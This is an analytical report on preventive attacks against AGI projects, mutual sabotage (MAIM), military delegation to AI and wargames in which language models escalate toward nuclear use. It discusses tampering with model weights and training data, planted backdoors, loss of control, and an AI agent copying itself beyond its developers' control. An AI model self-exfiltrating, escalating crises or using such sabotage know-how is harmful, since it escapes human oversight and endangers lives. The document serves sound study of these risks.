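A peaceful division is possible only if the gain from striking first does not exceed the two sides' combined costs of war. If *p_f* is 0.65 and *p_s* is 0.45, the gain is 0.20. If war costs each side 0.08, or 0.16 together, A insists on at least 0.57 and B will concede at most 0.53, so no division holds. If war costs each side 0.12, or 0.24 together, A will accept 0.53 and B will concede up to 0.57, so any division that gives A a share between those figures keeps the peace.

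Because the damage from war is measured as a share of the prize, a belief in decisive strategic advantage both raises the apparent gain from going first and makes the same damage seem smaller relative to the prize. If leaders came to think the prize was worth twice as much while the damage from war stayed the same, the 0.24 would fall to 0.12 and the peaceful range would disappear.

Nuclear weapons, by contrast, reduce the incentive to attack. A state can gain at most the whole prize by striking first, so a peaceful division always exists if the two sides' combined losses from war would exceed the prize's value. Writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI will not change this for the United States and China. A disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power would be extremely complex, nobody could rehearse it, and the defender could respond with decoys, random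 movements and isolated command networks. But Karl Mueller cautions in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. A government that thought its deterrent was about to fail would have the same motive to attack even if it was wrong.

### Why a promise would not be enough

Fearon's condition about striking first describes preemption. An attack on an unfinished AI project is usually preventive, and he explains prevention as a commitment problem. A rising state may sincerely promise not to exploit its future strength, but its rival knows that nothing will hold it to the promise once it is strong.

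A state is tempted to attack when a rival's AI project would cause a shift in power that is both large and quick. In an invented case, a state would win a war today with probability 0.5 and lose 0.12 by fighting, so it expects 0.38 from attacking. Once its rival has AGI, its chance of winning will be only 0.1. The rival would then concede at most 0.22 to avoid a war, which is the state's 0.1 plus the 0.12 that the rival would itself lose by fighting. The rival can also concede everything in dispute until it has AGI, but if that period makes up only a tenth of the total value, waiting is worth at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.22, or about 0.30, so the state attacks. The two could settle if AGI reduced the state's chance of winning only to 0.3, because waiting could then be worth up to 0.48. They could also settle if the chance still fell to 0.1 but the shift came slowly enough for the period before it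 to make up three tenths of the total value, because waiting could then be worth up to 0.45.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers how the United States could bind itself by writing into the specifications of its AI models that they must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. Delaney notes that Washington may be reluctant to restrict itself this much. China would also need a way to verify that the rule was there and that the models would obey it.

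Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large and rapid shifts in military power come from a decision to arm, which a rival can threaten to punish. If rivals could observe every such decision, the threat would deter states from arming and nobody would have to carry it out. When rivals cannot observe the decision, one state may try to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli, and the other may attack on suspicion alone. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

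They also conclude that the more effective preventive attacks are, the more often they hit states that were not arming. For example, a government might see a 30 percent chance that a rival's secret project will give the rival dominance, in which case the government would lose 80. If it attacked, it would lose 20 but be certain to stop the project. Waiting means an expected loss of 24, so the government attacks, although seven in ten such attacks would hit a harmless project. With a 70 percent chance of success, the attack would avert an expected loss of only 16.8, so the government would hold off.

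Uncertainty may strengthen the pressure to act, but it may also discourage leaders from taking great risks, according to a RAND study of preventive responses to AGI, summarised in Spanish as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*.

### How likely is an attack?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply preventive-war theory to AGI. They ask what would follow politically if rapid progress continued, setting aside whether AGI is technically close. They identify variables that shape the risk of preventive war, then use three scenarios to examine how pressure to secure the advantages of AGI, or to deny them to a rival, might lead to war. They conclude that such a war is unlikely, but that it is more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

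RAND's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps the working paper's three scenarios and two conclusions but compares preventive "attacks" rather than preventive wars. The new wording also covers a strike that doesn't lead to a wider war, whether or not the victim retaliates. So even if war is unlikely, limited attacks could be more likely.

Fearon's reasoning suggests why preserving a monopoly might be the stronger motive for attack. A state that already had AGI would attack from a position of strength and would expect its advantage to shrink as others caught up. A state without AGI would have to attack a project whose importance it could not yet confirm, and it might prefer to steal the model or build its own. If this is right, the state more likely to attack would also have a new and powerful system, and would be tempted to use it in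 the attack before learning much about how it behaves.

Nuclear history also suggests that the odds of an attack are low. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back despite having a clear target and a far larger arsenal. But the episode also shows that governments consider such attacks when they expect a rival to become much stronger.

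The odds of an attack depend heavily on what people believe about AI. In the newsletter *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) writes that, in RAND's view, the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Clark sees a dilemma for government advisers. Explaining how much AI could change may give leaders a reason to attack, but saying little leaves them to discover it in a crisis.

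For now the belief seems weak on both sides. Mazarr observes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. He adds that most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. He concedes that a single, obvious threshold on the way to superintelligence could change this.

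### Sabotage as a deterrent

The safety researcher Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Schmidt, and Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, think attacks are much more likely and that the threat of them could be useful. They argue that a state racing toward superintelligence would endanger every other state if it lost control and could dominate them if it kept control. Rivals therefore have reason to disable the project before it succeeds, and a government that expects them to do so has little to gain from racing. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and argue that the major powers are already in this situation.

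Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of possible attacks that begins with espionage. The second step is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with training data or model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants come next, followed by physical strikes on data centres, which they think are probably unnecessary. The top step is wider hostilities and threats against targets unrelated to AI.

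*Superintelligence Strategy* uses the term "intelligence recursion" for AI research that runs without people, and gives the example of 10,000 copies of a system, each working at a hundred times human speed. It argues that once people start such a process at full speed, they will probably lose control and be unable to return to a safer configuration, so sabotage would have to come before then. The paper predicts that the standoff between rival states would postpone superintelligence and prevent many losses of control.

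This is close to Debs and Monteiro's peaceful case, with spies and inspectors supplying the transparency. It is attractive to anyone worried about uncontrolled AI because it could restrain a reckless government that would never sign a treaty. But delay alone does not make anyone better at controlling the system that somebody eventually builds. Hendrycks and colleagues hope states will use the standoff to negotiate inspections, and they do not want it to last for decades.

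### Detection and red lines

Hendrycks and colleagues think that spying on AI projects is easy. They say a single unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most companies. Delaney agrees that China would watch American projects closely and would probably have time to react if progress accelerated over months or years. China could still be surprised by a sudden algorithmic breakthrough, or because influential people there seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that current language models can lead to superintelligence.

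Stolen documents might show how quickly a system was improving, but a government would still have to predict how the system could affect the balance of power. Mazarr doubts that intelligence about this would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. A related difficulty, which Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe identify in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, is that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. A large data centre might be training a model to design weapons or running a chatbot, and companies have commercial reasons to build more data centres whatever their government intends.

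The lack of a clear line makes the threat harder to use. Unlike a nuclear launch, which is a distinct event, an AI project can grow by small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Delaney collects two answers, drawing on MAIM's critics and on a reply by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja. One is that ambiguous threats can still deter. NATO countries have never said exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before they shoot it down, yet Russia presumably flies more cautiously than it would if nobody ever fired. The other is that attacks can themselves show where the line is, since a state would begin with minor sabotage and leave time to negotiate.

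The comparison with aircraft is imperfect because an AI project keeps what it gained from every step its rivals tolerated, whereas an intruding aircraft that turns back leaves the situation much as it was. Minor sabotage also works as a warning only if the victim recognises it as sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend improving cyberattacks that can pass for ordinary faults in a training run. Such an attack may delay a project with little risk of retaliation, but engineers who mistake it for a bug will fix it and carry on. An attacker who wants to send a warning therefore has to give up some concealment.

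### Effectiveness and retaliation

Critics and supporters disagree about how much damage an attacker could do, partly because they have different targets in mind. Mazarr says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues consider attacks on a single project, whose computers currently sit in a few very large buildings. They argue that burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and would still leave cooling problems and a risk from insiders.

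Data centres are vulnerable to attack. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. But those were wartime attacks on commercial infrastructure in third countries, so they are weak evidence of whether a government would start a conflict by attacking a nuclear-armed state's most valuable project on that state's own soil.

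Delaney expects fear of retaliation to weigh heavily on China, because nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars. But Mueller points out that sabotage, hacking and assassination may be hard to trace, which weakens any threat to retaliate. Fear of retaliation therefore pushes an attacker toward these covert methods, which are lower on the escalation ladder and probably delay the rival's project for less time.

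Mazarr's deeper objection is that MAIM inverts nuclear deterrence. In the Cold War each side could absorb a first strike and retaliate, so neither gained by going first. Under MAIM, a state gains by striking before its rival finishes building a superintelligence. It may also gain by finishing its own before it is attacked, since a superintelligence might be able to block any later attack. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) feared that each side would watch the other with near paranoia, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the danger of misreading and propose clear escalation ladders, remote data centres and inspections to reduce it, though these measures help most while states still trust each other enough to arrange them.

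Delaney estimates a roughly 25 percent chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more, assuming for simplicity that the United States leads. He gets this figure by multiplying three rough estimates. He gives a 70 percent chance that China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that its attacks delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down.

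By Delaney's own definitions, a six-month delay needs only the first two steps, which have a combined probability of 42 percent. The third step determines what happens afterwards. The same figures imply a 17 percent chance that China carries out a damaging attack and the United States refuses to stop. This outcome should cause the most worry about losing control, because a damaged project would keep running during a confrontation. The estimates are one person's judgment, and the steps influence each other. Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

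His 42 percent estimate does not necessarily contradict RAND's low probability of war, because his estimate includes cyberattacks and unattributed sabotage, which a victim may respond to without going to war.

### Mutual sabotage in game models

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race between the United States and China as a game in which sabotage is an option. In the simplest version, which the two countries play once, mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

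This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with sabotage in place of acceleration. MAIM is supposed to avoid this outcome by making sabotage conditional on a dangerous bid for dominance, but in a single round with simultaneous choices, a state can't make sabotage conditional on what its rival does.

Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of a preemptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that might follow from AGI. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. The prisoner's dilemma report by Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, found that repetition could help sustain restraint. Both results can hold because repetition gives players a chance to punish cheating, but it may also let one of them build a lead that makes later punishment useless.

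Only the last extension points toward cooperation. Root includes risks that accumulate for everyone, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems and AI that does not follow its developers' intentions. Root finds that these risks could create conditions for joint efforts against proliferation. A shared danger can therefore favour restraint in sabotage too, if the players take it seriously enough.

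### What people do in exercises

Exercises show how people reason when they must choose. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of RAND's *Two Moonshots* scenario, in which participants advise the US president. They first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, a leading American company crosses a performance threshold that it says represents AGI and asks for government support.

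Participants spent much of their time discussing whether to believe these claims and whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Those who expected a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. People who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter Chinese progress or accelerate American progress. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

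The exercise supports the claim that belief in a first-mover advantage drives haste, since participants who faced the same facts disagreed about how fast to move depending on whether they held that belief. It is weaker evidence about whether a state would attack a rival's project, because countering Chinese progress can mean many things short of sabotage. The participants also advised one government on a prepared scenario, with no Chinese team to respond to their choices.

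RAND has other exercises on related dangers. Girven's introduction to the series in RAND's newsletter listed *Cyber Surprise* among the scenarios for future reports. RAND's list of Abby Doll's publications includes a 2026 report on *Breakwater*, a game about instability in the US–Chinese AI rivalry. RAND describes the game's results as initial observations.

Players have launched attacks in a game developed outside RAND, described in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). They play key actors in the AI race, including governments such as those of the United States and China. The game's developers found that governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI, and that concern about this had grown over time. Such games are good at revealing moves that planners have overlooked, but they can't show how likely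 an attack is. Players risk nothing by starting a war, and they learn from the rules how powerful AI will become, which real leaders would have to guess.

### What a strike achieved at Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that Israel expected Iraq to use for making nuclear weapons. The raid achieved its immediate aim with little loss to Israel, but Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that its long-term effects were mixed. Iraq had to take a slower and technically harder route to a bomb, but the attack also led it to start a secret nuclear weapons programme. Ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build nuclear weapons. Its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

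The bombing of Osirak destroyed a building but left Iraq with its scientists and, more importantly, its motive. A strike on a data centre would have the same limits, since the engineers, the research and any copies of the model kept elsewhere would usually survive. International inspectors had access to Osirak, but the programme that followed was hidden from them. An attack on a visible AI project could likewise lead its owner to build one that outsiders knew much less about.

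Supporters of a strike could reply that Israel needed only a delay, since a war happened to interrupt Iraq's program before it produced a bomb. They could add that the chips and electricity for training an advanced model would be harder to hide than Iraq's laboratories were. Both points have merit, although more efficient algorithms would weaken the second. Osirak is also a poor guide to how China or the United States would react, because Iraq could not respond with a comparable attack. The value of delaying an AI project would depend on whether researchers used the time to make systems easier to control and whether the two governments used it to negotiate.

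### From an attack to a loss of control

Fear of an attack can make a state hurry even if no attack comes. For example, a government with a nearly finished AI system might face a 20 percent risk of losing control if it deploys now, or 5 percent if it first tests for six months. In this example, the system could protect itself from sabotage once deployed, and the government considers a successful enemy strike as bad as losing control. With no threat of attack, the government tests. If it expects a 10 percent chance of a successful strike in each month of testing, the project has a 53 percent chance of surviving all six months, and the overall chance of success falls to about 50 percent. Deploying at once is then the better choice, with an 80 percent chance of success. If the monthly chance of a successful strike is only 2 percent, testing is still better, with an 84 percent chance of success.

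A government would probably prefer being attacked to losing control, but that may not be enough to make it wait. If it valued the outcome of a strike half as much as success, testing under the higher threat would be worth about 0.74, which is less than 0.80. The threat of sabotage can therefore discourage a state from starting a dangerous project, but make it rush a project that is almost finished. MAIM reduces the risk of losing control if it works early, but may increase that risk if it doesn't work until late.

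Secrecy removes people who might notice a fault, such as the outside evaluators who found the monitoring exploit at OpenAI. A government expecting spies and saboteurs would have good reason to exclude outsiders, or admit only a few with security clearance. Staff worried about the system would also have fewer people they could legally tell.

The case for dispersal is stronger. Mazarr recommends hiding, spreading out and hardening AI infrastructure so that nobody can expect to benefit from a strike, and RAND's AGI Rideout strategy also relies on resilience. In Fearon's terms, this reduces the gain from going first. But dispersal also puts copies of a model in more places, under more people's care, and operators would have to shut down more sites if the system started acting against them. A switch that could halt every site at once would help them do so, but an enemy would have a strong reason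 to seek control of it.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their data centres. Delaney notes that someone who favours MAIM might also oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is happening and sabotage the project without missiles. But the same weaknesses would help thieves steal the model, and could help an AI agent copy itself to computers outside its developers' control.

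Sabotage may also make the system less reliable. If an enemy has altered a model's training data or weights, its developers may see strange behaviour and not know whether tampering or their own mistake caused it. A careful team would discard the model and start again, but a team under pressure to finish might patch the visible problem and continue. Suspicion of sabotage can also restrain a government. Delaney suggests that if China merely claimed to have planted a backdoor, the United States might stop trusting its own models with sensitive military work.

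## Judging whether faster conflict takes decisions away from people

A government that rushes an unfinished AI project gives up weeks or months of testing. In combat, commanders may have only minutes or seconds, and they may let software decide because people can't decide in time. The danger depends on how much of the decision people still make after software prepares it, and on what the software recommends.

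### How speed leads to delegation

Short warning of a nuclear attack is the oldest form of this pressure. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), leaders traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and weigh a response. Boost-glide weapons cut this to less than ten minutes because they steer around sensors, so defenders detect them later. They are not much faster than ballistic missiles.

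When warning time shrinks, the time left to decide shrinks by a larger proportion, because some steps take as long as they did before. Suppose a government has 20 minutes of warning. It needs six to confirm the warning, four to get its leaders on a secure line and three to send an order, which leaves seven to decide. If the warning time falls to 14 minutes, one minute is left. If it falls to nine, the other steps no longer fit, so the government has to skip confirmation, authorise somebody in advance, or let software do part of the work.

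A country could also arrange its forces so that it doesn't have to decide how to respond before the missiles land. If its submarines would survive an attack, it can wait. Short warning times therefore create the most pressure to automate where leaders fear that a first strike would kill them or destroy their weapons.

Commanders may also automate because they think the enemy already has. Suppose that, on some common scale, a force that keeps human approval would suffer a loss of 50 if the opponent's systems fired without waiting for approval, and no loss otherwise. Automating brings an expected loss of 5 from malfunctions, whatever the opponent does. Automating is then better if the chance that the opponent has automated exceeds 10 percent. A force would find it hard to convince a rival that the chance is lower than that, because a drone that waits for an operator's approval looks just like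 one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other overnight. Two forces that both prefer human approval could therefore each automate out of suspicion, which is a form of the security dilemma.

### What a reviewer can do in 29 seconds

Outside nuclear command, the problem is often the number of decisions people must review. Five reviewers working eight-hour shifts have 40 hours between them, or 144,000 seconds. They can spend 144 seconds on each recommendation if a decision-support system produces 1,000 a day, but only about 29 seconds if it produces 5,000.

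Even those figures hold only if reviewers take no breaks and recommendations arrive at a steady rate. If 1,500 of the 5,000 recommendations arrived in one hour, each would get 12 seconds of review, even with all five reviewers on duty. Spending five minutes on each of the 5,000 would take more than 50 reviewers.

Hurried reviewers also miss a larger share of the errors. Suppose 2 percent of the recommendations are wrong, and reviewers catch 90 percent of the errors when they have 144 seconds per recommendation but only half when they have 29. At 1,000 recommendations a day, 2 of the 20 errors get through. At 5,000 a day, 50 of the 100 errors get through, which is 25 times as many.

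Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and stop looking for evidence against it, makes this worse. A reviewer who has seen the software get 200 cases right has some reason to trust it on the next one, and rejecting a recommendation usually takes more explaining than accepting it. More time may not help much if the reviewer sees only the evidence the software selected. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, warn that officials who come to rely on such advice may carry out proposed actions with minimal deliberation.

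Still, a unit that receives 5,000 recommendations but can properly check only 1,000 could discard the other 4,000 instead of approving them. It will be reluctant to do so if its commanders see every unused recommendation as a missed target, or believe that the enemy is using all of its own. Rules such as the US directive on autonomous weapons call for human judgment over the use of force, but they don't add to the 29 seconds a reviewer has for each recommendation.

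### Flash wars and flash crashes

A flash war, in which automated attacks happen too fast for humans to control, could start with a misreading. Software on a patrol drone might classify an approaching drone as a threat and jam its signals. The other side's software might treat the jamming as the start of an attack and fire at the source, and a missile battery might then fire back. Each system would have followed its instructions, but nobody would have tested the systems together because each side keeps its rules secret. For this reason, AI Frontiers predicts that opposing military systems will first interact in a live crisis.

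*Algorithmic Stability*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, lists flash wars among the dangers that writers on military AI foresee. It also describes a slower danger, that defence planners will rely on brittle AI recommendations without being able to inspect how they were produced.

The term comes from the stock market. On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by about 9 percent and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Regulators found that a large investor's program had been selling futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion at a pace tied to trading volume, regardless of price. Other firms' high-speed programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. The fall in futures prices ended after an automatic safeguard on the Chicago exchange stopped trading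 for five seconds.

No program had to malfunction for this to happen, and the same could be true of weapons. But the traders had already authorised their programs to act without asking. A flash war would require both sides to have delegated the decision to fire, at least where their forces met. Physical weapons are also slower than trades. Missiles take minutes to arrive, ships take days, and ammunition runs out, so people would have chances to intervene that the traders did not. Cyberattacks and electronic jamming allow fewer of these chances.

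War would be worse in other ways. An exchange can pause trading for everybody, but nobody can pause two opposing armed forces at once, and one that paused alone might be destroyed. Falling prices attract buyers who see a bargain, whereas casualties create pressure to retaliate. The exchanges also cancelled the most absurd trades of that afternoon, but military losses such as a sunk ship can't be reversed.

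A flash war is therefore more likely to begin as a few minutes of local fighting than as a world war lasting seconds. Leaders would still have to choose whether to continue it, possibly with dead soldiers on both sides and no reliable account of which system fired first. The comparison with markets doesn't show how often this would happen, because trading programs interact constantly and opposing weapons seldom do. Even rare trading failures therefore show up, and engineers learn from them. With weapons, less contact means fewer accidents but also less practice in preventing them.

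### A human check and a delegated response

On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at the command centre for the country's early-warning satellites. The system reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

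Invented figures show why he was right to doubt the alarm. Suppose the chance of an American attack on any given night was 1 in 10,000, and the satellites detected 99 percent of real attacks but gave a false alarm on one night in 1,000. After an alarm, the chance of a real attack would be only 9 percent. Now suppose one in a hundred real attacks would involve so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few. The chance that this alarm was real would then fall to 0.2 percent. A computer could do the same calculation, but only if its designers had included the size of a plausible attack.

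Petrov's job was to report what he saw, and other people would have decided whether to launch. Nobody knows what they would have done if he had confirmed the alarm. An officer who trusted the warning system more might well have confirmed it, so the case shows what a human check can add but not how reliable such checks are.

The Soviet Union also prepared for an attack that left nobody in Moscow able to give orders. Perimeter, a system that entered service in the mid-1980s, partly automated the order to retaliate. According to Soviet officers who described it after the Cold War, leaders could activate it in a crisis. It then monitored for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and for loss of contact with the high command. If it detected both, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker, who could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. The designers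 had considered leaving people out altogether but kept them for this last step.

One of those officers, Valery Yarynich, argued that Perimeter made it easier for leaders to wait. If they were confident they could retaliate after an attack, they did not have to launch on a warning that might be false. Perimeter could also have discouraged an enemy that knew about it from trying to kill the leadership, but the Soviet Union kept it secret.

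In Schelling's model, both sides strike once *P*, the chance of being attacked anyway, exceeds 1 − *h*, where *h* is the first-mover advantage. A check like Petrov's lowers *P* by filtering out false alarms. It could also raise *h* if it took long enough for a surprise attack to do more damage. Delegated retaliation lowers *h* because a surprise attack gains less, but it raises *P* if the system can misfire.

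Suppose *h* is 0.9 and *P* is 0.12. The limit is 0.10, so both sides attack. If delegated retaliation on both sides lowered *h* to 0.5 and raised *P* to 0.15, the limit would be 0.5 and both would wait. But if *P* had started at only 0.02, both would have waited anyway, and delegation would only have added accidents. A delegated response therefore helps most when both sides are already close to attacking.

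What sets off the response also matters. Perimeter checked for explosions, which are hard to mistake for anything else. Automating a launch on warning might also reduce what an attacker gains from surprise, but it would turn an error like the one in 1983 into a nuclear attack.

States can have reasons other than speed to delegate control of nuclear weapons to machines. RAND describes Status-6, a Russian drone that would carry a nuclear weapon across the ocean to the American coast at perhaps 100 kilometres an hour, presumably after a first strike on Russia. At that speed, 5,000 kilometres would take about two days. The drone would need autonomy because communicating underwater is difficult, which might also prevent Russia from recalling it if the war ended before it arrived.

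### What happened when language models played the game

RAND studied machines and deterrence in a wargame before modern language models existed. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) recommended wargaming more scenarios and evaluating new weapons and operating concepts for their potential to escalate a conflict. According to a summary on DefenceTalk, deterrence used to be largely about people understanding other people, and now involves additional kinds of understanding. For example, an admiral might have to guess how a rival's software will interpret a ship's change of course.

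Rivera and colleagues ran games in which one language model controlled eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. They tested five models in three starting situations, with ten games for each combination. All the models escalated at first, even when the game began without a conflict, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the games. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02.

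Nuclear attacks were rare for most models. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none. In the neutral scenario, nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 percent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, and about 7 percent for GPT-4-Base, which lacked the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. The escalation scores also depend on the weight given to each type of action. A peaceful step counts for −2 and a nuclear attack for 60, so 30 peaceful steps offset one nuclear attack. Rivera and colleagues also gave some countries conflicting goals from the start. They call the work an illustrative proof of concept.

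Simple changes to the set-up can reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) partly repeated the experiment with one small model, Mistral-7B. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted lowered the average escalation score by 57 percent. Reducing the temperature, which controls how random the output is, lowered the score by up to 48 percent. The de-escalation prompt also reduced nuclear actions to zero, from a baseline average of 0.08 per country, or about six across all ten games.

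Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But their experiment did not measure whether the countries achieved their other goals, so it does not show whether restraint made those goals harder to achieve. An officer can also prompt a model to be bold. If fewer than 50 words can make a model much more cautious, a similarly short prompt could probably make it more aggressive.

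### How the models compare with human experts

A model that escalates in a game may only be doing what people would do. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised an American president during a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. In the first of two moves, they set rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they responded after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Three OpenAI models simulated teams playing the same game.

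The frequency with which GPT-3.5 chose an action did not differ significantly from the experts' on 16 of the 21 possible actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. The models were sometimes more restrained than the experts. In the first move, they were more likely to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for automated targeting.

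The human teams were often aggressive too. After a restrained first move, they chose aggressive actions in the second move 65 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for GPT-4 and 86 percent for GPT-4o. The humans and the models differed more in how they reached their decisions. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed with one another, and describing them all as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to their choices. A commander who used such a simulation to hear a range of opinions would therefore hear mostly the same opinion.

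Instructions could also have unintended effects. The president's priorities were to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation, in that order. When Lamparth and colleagues included these priorities in the instructions, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels.

### Nuclear crises with newer models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

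At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and there were threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Nuclear threats and attacks led the opponent to de-escalate only a quarter of the time. Models launched all-out attacks three times. Gemini chose to do so once, and the other two attacks happened when the game's random accidents escalated a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2.

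The 95 percent is the share of games in which either side used nuclear weapons at least once, though some newspapers treated it as the chance that an AI system would choose them. The games averaged nearly 16 turns, or about 31 decisions between the two sides. If each decision carried an independent 10 percent chance of nuclear use, 96 percent of games would include it. With a 2 percent chance, nearly half would. A model that usually shows restraint can therefore still be dangerous if people consult it throughout a long crisis and follow its advice.

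The rules also rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a big enough lead won the game. The game counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn. A human leader would also think about the dead, allies and the aftermath of the war. The results may be better evidence that the models understood the game than of what they would recommend to a president.

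GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when a scenario had a deadline. It crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The deadline meant that a losing side would soon lose for good, and that the opponent would have little or no chance to reply to a last-minute attack. It did not give the models less time to think, so the result is closer to prevention than to a decision made in haste, and is weak evidence that haste makes AI systems dangerous. Payne adds that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from the rest of the story.

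*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) uses a game that favors attack even more. Only one of its two fictional countries has nuclear weapons, retaliation is impossible, and launching always wins. The experiment presents the decision as a move in a board game because several of the nine models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. It is therefore a better test of what keeps a model from choosing a winning move than of how often a model would recommend a launch.

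The largest of these experiments found much less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 9,514 prompts five times each, producing about 380,000 answers. The prompts about crises offered five options, from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model. GPT-5.2 rarely chose nuclear use when it answered single questions in this experiment, but often did in Payne's long game, which rewarded escalation. This suggests that the set-up matters at least as much as the model.

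The models also gave different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. On 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

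The models also chose nuclear threats or nuclear use more often when they advised North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when they advised the United States (10 percent). Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this difference may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine. Sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for three of the eight models, by between 4 and 8 percentage points.

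The experiment had no human comparison group, and fixed options leave out much of what diplomats do. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of the crisis questions, the models chose it 19 percent of the time. They often proposed a combination of the listed options or attached conditions to one of them.

### From a simulated choice to a deployed adviser

If a model recommends nuclear use in a simulation, that shows it can do so under the instructions it was given, which refutes any claim that it never would. The simulation can't show how often a deployed adviser would recommend nuclear use, because armed forces would give that adviser their own instructions, documents and tools. Jensen and colleagues say that each configured system needs its own tests.

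In most of these games the model's choice also took effect immediately, whereas a model deployed as an adviser would make its recommendation to a person, who could ignore it, question it or never read it. None of these experiments measured automation bias directly, because each had either people or machines making the choices. The most useful missing experiment would measure it by giving experienced officers the same crisis with and without a model's advice, varying the time they had, and seeing how their decisions changed.

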